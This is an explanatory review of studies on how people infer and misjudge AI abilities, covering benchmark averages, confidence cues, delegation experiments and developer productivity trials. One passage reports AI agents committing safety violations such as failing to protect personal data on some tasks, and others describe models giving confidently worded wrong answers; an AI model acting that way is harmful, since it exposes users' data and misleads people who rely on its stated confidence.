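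The predictions for individual pairs also suggest that difficulty matters, as it did in the mathematics experiment. If a model correctly answers a simple question about colours, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a complicated chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. The subject of the questions matters too, as a wrong answer in chemistry was very likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism.

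Respondents who explained their reasoning had quite different ideas of what makes a question hard for a computer. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Another thought that both questions "can be answered through searching online", and concluded that the model would do badly on the second as well. A third expected the model to succeed because "this question is just math".

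### Training a model to predict people's inferences

There are too many pairs of questions to ask people about all of them, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict people's responses. For each pair, BERT received the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right, and it learned to estimate the probability that a person's belief about the second question would change. The researchers trained five copies on 18,480 judgments and averaged their predictions.

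They tested BERT on the remaining 492 pairs. At least eight people had judged each pair, and their majority verdict counted as one judgment. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT gave the first a higher probability 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task scored 69%. Much of what people infer therefore depends on what the questions are about, and their inferences are consistent enough for a program to learn the pattern.

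GPT-4 scored only 64%, so it was worse than the much smaller BERT at predicting what people would conclude about a language model. However, GPT-4 was given ten examples, while BERT was given thousands. The choice of test pairs also somewhat inflated the 81%. The researchers took two thirds of the pairs from the 1% that an earlier version of BERT rated most likely to change beliefs, and one third from the 1% it rated least likely. Pairs in between would presumably be harder to predict.

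### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. For each pair of questions, let b be the person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly. The model earns b points if it does and α × (1 − b) points if it doesn't, so it scores well when people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The final score is the total divided by the highest possible total, so it lies between 0 and 1.

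The number α is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the good done by a right one. It makes sense to use the model only when the chance of a right answer exceeds α / (1 + α), a threshold of 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The table gives the scores at four thresholds, with each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
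| Llama-2 (7) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo (size not published) | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 (size not published) | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the models tested and Alpaca matched them worst. When mistakes mattered most, the two positions were reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too much where mistakes are serious.

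The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At the 50% threshold, the best and worst models are 0.103 apart, but at 99% the gap is only 0.013. GPT-4 still comes first at 90%. Each score is an estimate from 500 random pairs, given without a margin of error. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on the questions a model got wrong. If GPT-4 got a quarter of the 500 wrong, its last place depends on about 125 pairs. A second scoring method also put GPT-4 first at 50% and last at 99%, but it relied on the same estimates of what people believe.

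Vafa and colleagues modelled those beliefs rather than observing them. Where BERT predicted no change, they kept the belief that people start with. Otherwise they moved it towards the average belief of survey respondents who had seen a right answer or a wrong one, by an amount that depended on BERT's prediction. The resulting beliefs are moderate: the scores at the 99% threshold imply that people would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. Someone who insisted on 99% certainty would hardly have used any of the models, so the table doesn't directly measure how they do on the questions people choose to give them.

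A good model can also score lower than a worse one at the 99% threshold even if no one overestimates it. Suppose people put the chance of success at 65% after any right answer and at 55% after any wrong one. One model gets 90% of questions right, another gets 50% right, and both make their mistakes at random. On average, people will expect the first to succeed 64% of the time and the second 60%. By the formula above, the better model scores higher at the 50% threshold (0.61 against 0.50) but lower at the 99% threshold (0.38 against 0.40). Yet people underestimate the better model by 26 percentage points and overestimate the worse one by 10. The better model scores lower at the 99% threshold because its many right answers make people more confident about every question, including those it will get wrong.

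More direct evidence comes from individual cases in which respondents raised their estimate and the model then failed. The 70-billion version of Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity from income and saving figures, but got a short sum with brackets and negative numbers wrong. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. It also solved a puzzle about three football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the same kind of failure within a single concept, where models answered the key questions correctly without having grasped it.

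Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether people make better inferences about other people than about language models. Respondents saw answers to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, some from people and some from language models, without knowing which were which, so they had to judge both by the same rule. The more confident they were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. For the language models, this connection was less clear. The experiment used respondents' stated beliefs, which makes it better evidence than the table, but it covered only two tasks and the answers of 15 people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, reports the difference as if it held for the whole survey.

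All eight models are also old. The best models of late 2026 would get most of these benchmark questions right, so a person who assumed that success in one subject meant success in the next would usually be correct. People would make the same mistake with a current model only if it failed in a subject they had good reason to think it had mastered.

### One general ability or several

The survey showed people a single answer before each judgement. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* tracked people's beliefs over a much longer series of results. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of twelve trivia questions, each set on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions they and a teammate had each got right. Half had a human teammate and half had an AI teammate. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the human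 teammates in each subject, so both groups saw much the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

A third of the participants never learned the actual scores. They expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right out of twelve than they did themselves, and another person only 0.8 more. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human teammate much more than for an AI. They apparently didn't assume that the AI would find the same questions as hard as they did. This agrees with the mathematics experiment, in which difficulty lowered expectations less for ChatGPT than for a person.

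The researchers used item response theory to model how people judged their teammates' abilities. One version of the model gave each teammate a single ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each of the four subjects. For AI teammates, the single-ability version assigned a typical probability of 16% to the estimates that participants made in their last four sets, and the four-ability version assigned 18%. Random guessing among the 13 possible scores would give 8%. Participants had therefore noticed that the AI was better at some subjects than at others, but allowing for this improved the model's predictions only a little.

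Participants still expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to be more strongly correlated than a person's. Differences between participants may explain part of this. Someone with a high opinion of AI will rate it highly in every subject, and opinions of AI may vary more than opinions of a stranger called Anna or Felix. But such differences are a harder way to explain how participants reacted to the first results of the less accurate AI models. They had initially overestimated these models overall but underestimated them in mathematics and video games. After one round of results, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four subjects, which made their estimates for mathematics and video games less accurate.

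People carry their estimates of an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even when the tasks have almost nothing in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about images, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. For every 10 percentage points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. A person who finished the image questions believing the AI was 85% accurate would begin planning a trip with an estimate about 15 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was 35% accurate.

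The three tasks used the same AI, and poor results on one can be a sign of a generally poor system. The researchers' view that a rational person would start afresh with each task is therefore too strict. Even if participants were right to carry over some of their belief, they could still have carried over too much.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who saw a robot succeed or fail at one task changed their trust in it most for similar tasks, but also changed it for dissimilar ones. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) tested whether an AI's confident mistakes on mathematics questions would affect trust in its answers to trivia questions, and the reverse. Trust in the two kinds of answers diverged, so people at least partly confined their distrust to the subject in which they had seen the mistakes.

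### Whether people learn from experience

Rambachan told MIT that people may get better at such inferences by using language models more. The trivia experiment partly supports this. Participants' estimates of their teammates' overall scores improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed slowly. At the end, participants still rated the more accurate AI models about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. Even after 16 sets, their estimates for individual subjects were still too close to the AI's average.

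Learning where an AI is weak may be harder still when the user has to spot the mistakes. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people recordings of 16 French passages with an English machine translation of every sentence. Participants could send any sentence to a professional translator before another AI system used the resulting text to answer a question. They gained points if the answer was right and lost points if they had missed a harmful error, and each sentence they sent to the translator reduced their reward.

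People with intermediate or fluent French earned more points as they went along. People with basic French didn't, and they tended to send off more sentences than necessary. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the game, but the difference between the groups suggests that people also need to know enough to recognise a mistake.

Participants mostly noticed translations that were incomplete or sounded unnatural. Errors related to the topic remained the hardest to detect, even though topic was a useful clue: most of the eleven passages with harmful errors were about sport, and most of the five good translations were about science. With only 16 passages, people understandably missed this pattern. But users of a chatbot whose answers always read well have few awkward sentences to go by, so they depend more on knowing which subjects it is bad at.

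Experience with one AI can also mislead people about another. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes students who were used to capable general chatbots and expected the same ability from the weaker assistant built into Colab, an online programming environment. They misjudged what it could do and what information it could access, and they adjusted their expectations only after more than five failures.

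Vafa and colleagues estimated one generalization function for everybody, but they note that the true function may differ between people and change over time. In the experiment with grammar, travel and images, participants who were more inclined to trust automation began with higher expectations, by about 8 percentage points for each point on a five-point scale. Those who knew more about AI were also more optimistic. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that errors on easy tasks may put off people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, although these errors had no clear effect on participants as a whole. That would make sense if people who follow the subject already expect AI to fail at easy tasks.

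## Why the evidence people see is unrepresentative

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which of an AI's answers people saw, and often told them whether each answer was right. In ordinary life, people rely on benchmark scores, answers they can't easily check, examples that others post online, and whatever version of the AI they happen to use. Even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and never assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and AI will misjudge a model if this evidence doesn't reflect how well it does the tasks they want to give it.

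### Average scores

A benchmark score is an average, and users may run into a model's weak spots more often than the average suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains this by analogy to a bridge whose supports are questions an AI can answer exactly. The AI has to estimate the answer to a question between two supports from the nearest support on each side, so its answers are less reliable on wide spans than on narrow ones.

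Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who considers an average over 6 metres unsafe would decide whether to cross based on which of the two figures they knew. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why people who arrive at a bus stop at random wait, on average, longer than half the average interval between buses, since more of them arrive during the long intervals.

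Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's average to 3.4, which is well within the limit. But the walker still covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the walker's average is still 36% higher than the average span. Gans suggests that this is why models keep failing in surprising ways even as their scores improve.

In the mathematical version, the correct answer drifts at random from one question to the next, so nearby questions have similar answers and distant ones may not. If a question is at distance *a* from the support on one side and *b* from the support on the other, the AI's expected squared error is

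error = (a × b) / (a + b)

The error is zero at a support and largest in the middle of a span, where it is 0.5 for a 2-metre span and 2 for an 8-metre span. Averaged over a whole span, it equals one sixth of the span's length. The error that users experience is therefore proportional to the length of the spans they experience, which is

experienced span = average span × (1 + V²)

Here V is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their average. On the bridge, V is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. If the supports are placed at random, V is 1, and users experience twice the error they would expect from the average span.

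Where a developer adds knowledge also matters. A new support in the middle of each 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, while one in the middle of each 2-metre span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres. The average span is 3.3 metres either way, but weighted by the distance the walker covers on each span, it is 3.6 metres in the first case and 6.6 in the second. Unevenness therefore persists as systems improve only if developers add knowledge in much the same pattern as before. They can reduce it by working on the longest spans, but a benchmark that counts every span equally gives them no reason to.

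The conclusion that benchmarks are too optimistic also assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge and that the benchmark gives every span the same weight, however wide it is. A benchmark with questions spread evenly along the bridge would give the correct figure of 6.8 metres. The assumption about users is also doubtful, because models tend to do best on tasks that are common in their training text, and people probably ask about common things more often than rare ones. If a walker covered 80% of the distance on the short spans, the average width of the span underfoot would be only 3.2 metres, and the figure of 5 would make the bridge look worse than it is.

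A later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), allows for a benchmark to overstate or understate an AI's usefulness to an organisation. An organisation loses more from an AI's errors than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses the AI for most are the ones the AI handles worst. This is one reason AIs that lead benchmarks can do less well on real work. A company that mainly needs common kinds of code could instead find that the benchmark had led it to underestimate the AI.

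An average can also hide rare but serious failures. According to arachnemag in *AI's Reliability Gap*, Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that AI agents' reliability was far behind their average accuracy. GPT-5.5 committed medium or severe safety violations, such as failing to protect personal data, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%. Someone who knew only how many tasks the agents had completed would overestimate how safe it is to let them work unsupervised.

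Averages would matter less if users could tell when an AI was far from any support. Suppose the supports are placed at random, and errors do just enough harm that using the AI for every task brings no net benefit. By Gans's formulas, a user who knew the likely error on each task would use the AI for about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of what flawless answers to every task would bring.

### Fluent answers and expressions of doubt

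Users would have much of this knowledge if models sounded unsure whenever they were likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people can tell from a model's answer. In the study, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

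The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer relative to the other options. For a trivia question, it is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false. Chatbots don't normally display either number.

In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Very little of the information in the models' internal confidence about which answers were wrong reached the participants.

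Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%. A person with accurate expectations about ordinary questions would have overestimated the models on these. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants' judgments were so much less reliable than the models' own confidence scores for separating right answers from wrong ones.

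Longer explanations made people more confident without measurably improving their judgment. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while answers with no explanation had about nine. Participants trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least. Across all three models, though, they picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Long, fluent answers therefore encourage overestimation, particularly among people who can't check the content. Few participants could, since when they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time.

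People's confidence in the model's answers was lowest after the phrase "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at spotting wrong answers. This selection simulated a model whose wording always matches its confidence, but no participant used such a model. The selection did not improve the accuracy of participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions.

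Such wording helps only if models express doubt in the right places, and newer models often don't. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with publicly available weights on 142 factual questions, asking each question both in full and with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

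Three quarters of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Doubt was a weak sign of error. Answers that expressed it were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't. The models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones. The researchers told the models to be concise and kept reasoning to a minimum, so the same models might express more doubt in other settings.

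*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how people respond when a model expresses doubt. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to find and place it. The person can't see the pieces, so they must judge from the AI's message whether it chose the right one. The researchers showed 210 people some of these moves with different messages and asked whether they would accept them. The AI was right on only about 36% of the moves.

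| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and doubt, expressed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and doubt, expressed when the AI's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

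With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones, much as participants in the *Nature* study accepted many wrong answers. Well-placed doubts more than halved this error, but the researchers could place them well only because they knew which moves were wrong. When the doubts were based on the AI's own estimates, 29 fell on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. Acceptance of those 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. For wrong moves about which the AI expressed no doubt, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a warning as reassurance. These figures cover few moves, and the differences from the condition with only a description were not statistically significant. They still suggest that misplaced doubt can make people underestimate the AI where it is right and trust it slightly more where it is wrong.

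Models can also express doubt by asking a question, but newer models don't necessarily do this more often. When Poelitz and colleagues gave other models the same instructions with pictures of the pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification 16.7% of the time and the later GPT-5.5 did so 6.2% of the time.

Marking the particular words an AI is uncertain about may be more useful than a general warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants described these markings as an "attention guide" that helped them decide what to check. Others complained that the AI's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers.

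People and models may also understand the same words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers. For "possible", the average was about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model uses the word the way it interprets it, a patient who reads that a treatment will "possibly" work may think the model is more pessimistic than it is. However, people disagree widely about "possible", with some putting it near zero and others near 50%. The study also didn't test how models use these words in their own answers.

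### Examples that spread

People are more likely to share an AI's absurd mistakes and astonishing successes than its ordinary answers. With enough users, even very rare mistakes give people many examples to share. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If each of them asked only one question a week and one answer in 100,000 was absurd, there would be about 9,000 absurd answers a week. If OpenAI made such answers ten times rarer, there would still be about 900 a week, or more than a hundred a day.

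Readers can therefore learn little from a screenshot about how often the model fails, because the screenshot would probably have appeared whether the error rate was high or low. Readers who treat it like a mistake they found themselves will underestimate the model. But some publicised failures are typical. The question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash spread online as a joke, yet most of the models in one test got it wrong. Readers can check whether a failure is typical by putting the same question to several models several times, which takes a few minutes.

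Publicised successes lead people to overestimate AI systems. A model that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts, and an announcement that mentions only the successful attempt will make the model look far more reliable than it is. Contests are better evidence because the organisers choose the problems. The Irish Times reports that AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. This was strong evidence of ability in contest mathematics, but people overestimate such systems when they assume the systems can also do everything that people find easier.

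The essay on jagged intelligence in The Yale Review argues that company blog posts, excited news reports and statements by experts have convinced the public that true artificial intelligence has arrived. The essay discusses the tone of the coverage but doesn't measure its effect. An Elon University survey is consistent with that claim. Nearly half of American adults said that language models were smarter than they themselves were, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*. But people could also have formed this opinion by using a chatbot, and it may be correct for many kinds of question.

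Selection is easier to measure in benchmarks, where the makers publish their rules for choosing questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of graduate-level questions from many subjects and includes only those that leading models had failed. When it came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, although chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests (University of Sydney, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*). The scores were accurate for those questions, but anyone who used them to judge the models' overall graduate-level knowledge would have greatly underestimated it. *Humanity's First Exam* has the same bias with easy questions, because it selected ones that models had failed.

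### Old, free and weaker models

Many people judge AI by models that are well behind the best. According to The Decoder, Karpathy traced casual users' low opinion of AI to the free version of ChatGPT and its voice mode. Voice mode is especially misleading. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that it still ran on a much weaker model from the GPT-4o era, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Users are unlikely to guess this, because an AI that can hold a spoken conversation seems more advanced than one that only types.

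Payment figures give a rough idea of how few people see the strongest models. According to Axios, more than 50 million ChatGPT users, or about 6%, pay for a subscription. Only about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). In the Elon University survey, 20% of language model users had access to a paid version, but only 4% paid for it themselves.

Many people with access to a paid AI tool presumably get it through an employer. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that people whose employers provide a paid tool are especially likely to use AI for work at least as much as for personal tasks. The most common paid tool was Microsoft Copilot, probably because many firms get it bundled with their office software. Users therefore don't always choose their paid tool for its ability.

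None of these surveys measured which model people had used, and payment is an imperfect guide to that. Someone on a free plan may have used a recent model, and a subscriber may only use voice mode. Subscribers also can't try every model. Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, and that Fable, a less powerful Anthropic model, had been offline for nearly three weeks in June because of American export controls.

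How often people use AI also affects how old their impressions are. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2026 Ipsos study in which 58% of the British public had used a language model but only 35% did so every week. Nearly a quarter of the public, then, had tried one but didn't use one weekly. Some of them may still be judging AI by a model from 2023 or 2024, although Ipsos doesn't report when they last used one.

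Enock and Margetts's own survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025 found much higher use. Of the 93% who had ever used a language model, nearly three quarters used one at least weekly. The Ipsos figures are probably more accurate, because Enock and Margetts recruited participants through an online panel, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Among the weekly users, 55.5% had started more than a year before. These people could have seen models improve if they tried newer ones on tasks that older ones had failed.

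Even regular users may never give a model the kind of task on which progress has been fastest. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, which was among the most common uses. An older model can often tell someone when a museum opens or how to remove a stain, so a newer one may seem little better. A programmer who gives a model several hours of work sees the difference much more clearly.

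Old and weak models mainly lead people to underestimate what the best AI can do, but they don't necessarily make people distrust the answers they get. In the British survey, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on health, law, elections, climate change and public services. A person can reasonably believe both that chatbots give good advice about a rash and that no AI could build a working program on its own. Fluent answers may have made them too confident in the medical advice, while years of asking simple questions have given them no evidence that AI can build such a program.

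People also overestimate AI when they hear about the best models and then use a weaker one. For example, someone who reads that AI has solved olympiad problems may expect too much of voice mode when asking it for help with a tax return.

Published research is another source of old evidence. Experiments with people take time, and models change while researchers analyse the results. Dreyfuss and Raux used GPT-3.5, as did Steyvers and colleagues. Readers who apply its error rates to the models of late 2026 will expect far too many mistakes.

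## What happens when people choose which work to give to AI

People act on their judgements of AI when they decide which work to hand over. In theory, a better model can even do worse in use if people give it the wrong questions. But whether handing over a task is a good idea depends on more than the AI's ability, because someone still has to explain the task and check the result. Let T be the time a person would need to do the task alone, *a* the time it takes to ask the AI, and *c* the time it takes to check the answer. If the AI fails with probability *f*, and the person then has to start from scratch, using the AI saves time on average when

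a + c + f × T < T

Suppose a memo takes 100 minutes to write, 10 to describe to an AI and 20 to check. Using the AI then saves time on average if it fails less than 70% of the time. But a sum that takes 10 seconds to do and 15 seconds to type isn't worth handing over, even to an AI that never fails.

Someone who misjudges how hard a task is for the AI has the wrong value for *f*. But people can also underestimate how long it takes to ask, or pass on wrong answers without checking them. They may care more about saving effort than time, or use AI out of habit. Several of these causes can operate at once, and experiments have only partly separated them.

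### Consultants and GPT-4

The experiment that introduced the "jagged frontier" studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, final version, March 2026). Each consultant first did a task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to do the main assignment without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some videos and documents on how to write prompts. Everyone with AI used the late-April 2023 version of GPT-4.

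Professionals at the firm designed two assignments that resembled the consultants' ordinary work and were meant to be about equally complex. In one, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts about these tasks.

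In the other assignment, 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when it received the instructions and all the material. The researchers had revised both assignments several times until GPT-4 was good at the shoe tasks and bad at the brand case.

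| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

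Consultants using AI finished the shoe tasks about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On the brand case, AI raised the share of wrong recommendations from about 16% to 35%.

Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the AI users' arguments more coherent and persuasive, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by their prose would have had little chance of spotting the mistakes.

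This casts some doubt on the quality gains in the shoe tasks, which had no correct answers and were scored entirely on graders' opinions. To check the gains, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had design students with footwear experience grade the work again. These graders found even larger gains, so it is unlikely that the work done with AI merely impressed people who knew nothing about shoes.

It is less clear why AI made consultants worse at the brand case. They may have thought GPT-4 could solve it because it was good at similar work, which would be a mistake about difficulty. But they could also have accepted a plausible answer without rereading the interviews, whatever they thought of GPT-4's ability. This second explanation fits the fact that consultants with AI finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner, even though the firm doesn't reward finishing early. Those who had received advice on prompts spent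 the least time and were wrong most often, although the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance. No consultant did both assignments, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have used AI for one and not the other.

The researchers tested only one task that was too hard for the AI, and they designed it so that a particular model from 2023 would fail. The 19-point loss in accuracy therefore doesn't show how often consultants encounter such tasks, and the best models of late 2026 might well solve the brand case. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when an AI gives a convincing wrong answer to skilled people who have the information to correct it.

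### Developers who thought they were faster

Experienced programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them even after months of using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 developers. The developers maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average.

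They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, along with those of a later experiment. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

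| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the experiment | 80 |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | 119 (102 to 139) |
| Measured from August 2025, some of the same developers | 82 (62 to 109) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 96 (85 to 109) |

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by a quarter, and it increased that time by almost a fifth.

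Misjudged difficulty probably accounts for part of this. AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. A change that is easy for someone who has spent five years on a project can be hard for a model that is new to it. However, Becker and colleagues warn that the experiment was too small to compare groups of tasks reliably.

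The developers checked the AI's work, so weak checking is a poor explanation for the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a good reason to keep using it. But Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that this doesn't fully explain why they thought they were faster when they were slower.

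### Whether the slowdown still stands

The slowdown is still a sound result for early 2025, but it no longer describes AI tools in general. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated time savings from AI were 18% for developers from the original study and 4% for new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect.

AI probably saved more time than the experiment measured, because developers kept their best uses of AI out of it. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One of them withheld tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

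An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if a developer withholds even one task on which AI would save a lot of time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each without AI, on which AI saves 5%, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21, or by almost half. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment will find a saving of 5%.

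METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell how much more. Some developers may also have declined to take part because the pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour.

The developers did have some idea of where AI would help. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced the time spent by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. Letting developers choose when to use AI should therefore work better than choosing at random.

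People may still overestimate the size of the benefit. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. These answers are consistent if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a day, even though the project barely needed one.

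On at least two questions, seven respondents reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could examine published work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. But the survey didn't measure anyone's actual speed or output, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so it can't show how much people typically exaggerate.

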